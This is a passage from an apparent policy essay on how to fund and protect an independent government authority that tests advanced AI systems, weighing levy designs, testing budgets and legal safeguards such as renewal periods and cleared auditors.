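Nationalisation would let the executive reduce the authority's income. If the government exempted its new AGI project from the levy, the authority would lose as much as if the company had left. If the project had to pay, the executive would still control the sales on which the levy was charged, and could reduce them by giving ministries AI services free of charge. A project that built weapons and sold nothing would pay nothing, although it might need the closest inspection.

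A levy on computing power would cover such a project, but officials would have to measure how much computing it used, and those figures might be classified. What the levy is based on also matters for private companies. The EU's Digital Services Act funds the supervision of very large online platforms through a fee of up to 0.05 per cent of a provider's worldwide net income, so a provider that makes a loss pays nothing. AI developers can have very large sales and still lose money, so a levy on their profits might raise very little.

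Revenue reports can also change quickly. Reports in mid-August 2026 had put OpenAI's run rate at just over $40 billion, which would have produced a levy of about $40 million instead of $70 million. A government would have to use audited revenue from a completed year. That would make the authority's income steadier, but it would lag behind a fast-growing industry.

Whether $135 million would pay for enough testing depends on the tests. If the authority spent $60 million on 150 specialists, at $400,000 each including overheads, and $15 million on security and inspections, it would have $60 million left for computing. If an advanced AI chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the authority could run almost 2,300 of them all year.

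Suppose the authority gives each new system 1,000 tasks and repeats every task ten times. At $100 an attempt, the 10,000 attempts cost $1 million, so the authority could test 60 systems a year. But if a system works for weeks on each attempt, and each attempt costs $10,000, testing one system costs $100 million, which is more than the whole computing budget. These prices are illustrative, but they show that the levy could pay for many short tests and still be too small for long ones. The authority would have to run fewer long attempts and might miss rare failures.

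The law could instead make developers supply the computing power for tests. This would save public money, but a developer could then see which tests the authority was running and might delay them. The authority would still need some computers of its own for tests it wanted to keep secret.

### Comparing the remedies

A government could combine several rules to keep the money secure and the overseer open to correction, but it would have to write each one into the law. Datla and Revesz (2013) surveyed American agencies in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* and found no single feature that all the supposedly independent ones shared. They argue that an agency has only the protections its statute gives it, so courts should not infer others from its reputation for independence. The law would therefore have to exempt the levy from apportionment explicitly.

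| Remedy | Danger it reduces | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A pooled levy on many companies | One company can threaten to stop paying | Companies can lobby together for a smaller levy |
| A formula set in law | Politicians can punish the overseer in yearly talks about the amount | The formula may stop matching the cost of the work |
| Renewal every six years | Nobody has a regular chance to correct the overseer | A hostile legislature can use the renewal date |
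| Surplus returned to the treasury | The overseer can build up wealth of its own | It may have too little saved if payments stop |
| Auditors with security clearance | Secrecy can hide waste or favouritism | The executive may refuse clearances |

A pooled levy spreads the cost over cloud providers, chip sellers and large business users as well as developers. If these companies had $500 billion of relevant revenue between them, a levy of 0.027 per cent would raise $135 million, and Anthropic's departure would cost the authority 13 per cent of its income instead of 48 per cent. The difficulty is deciding which revenue counts. Faivre and Cen ask, for example, whether electricity used for a search engine counts as AI use if the results indirectly produce data for training AI. A broad levy also gives more companies a reason to lobby against it.

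A formula could set the total according to the number and size of the systems that the authority must test, then divide it among the companies by revenue. Politicians would then have to change the law to punish the authority for a particular decision. But the cost of testing could rise suddenly, for example if attempts last for weeks, and a formula based on last year's methods would leave the authority short of money. An independent commission like Germany's for broadcasting could recommend changes between renewals.

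Renewal every six years would let legislators regularly reconsider the authority's powers and spending, with at least one presidential election between renewals. If they missed the deadline, the law could continue the old amount for another year. The authority's opponents would then gain less from delay, and a newly elected chamber might have time to act. A united government could still repeal the levy earlier.

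Returning surpluses would prevent the authority from building up large sums. It should still keep a reserve and receive the levy automatically, since the US consumer bureau had to run on its reserves when its acting head declined to request more money. A reserve of three months' spending under the $135 million budget would be about $34 million, and the authority could pay anything above that to the treasury. Returning the excess to the companies would give them another reason to press for fewer inspections.

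Auditors need access to secret material to judge whether the authority tests all developers equally strictly. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run evaluations on national security issues, because these require very sensitive knowledge. An auditor without clearance could check the authority's invoices but could not see whether it had ignored a dangerous result. In the United States the executive decides who gets clearance, so the law should require it to tell Congress whenever it refuses an auditor clearance.

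None of these rules would stop a president from appointing a head who inspected little. Congress could put the inspectors in the legislative branch, alongside its auditor, the GAO. But in 1986 the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so inspectors in that branch could test systems and publish the results, while an executive agency would have to decide which systems to license.
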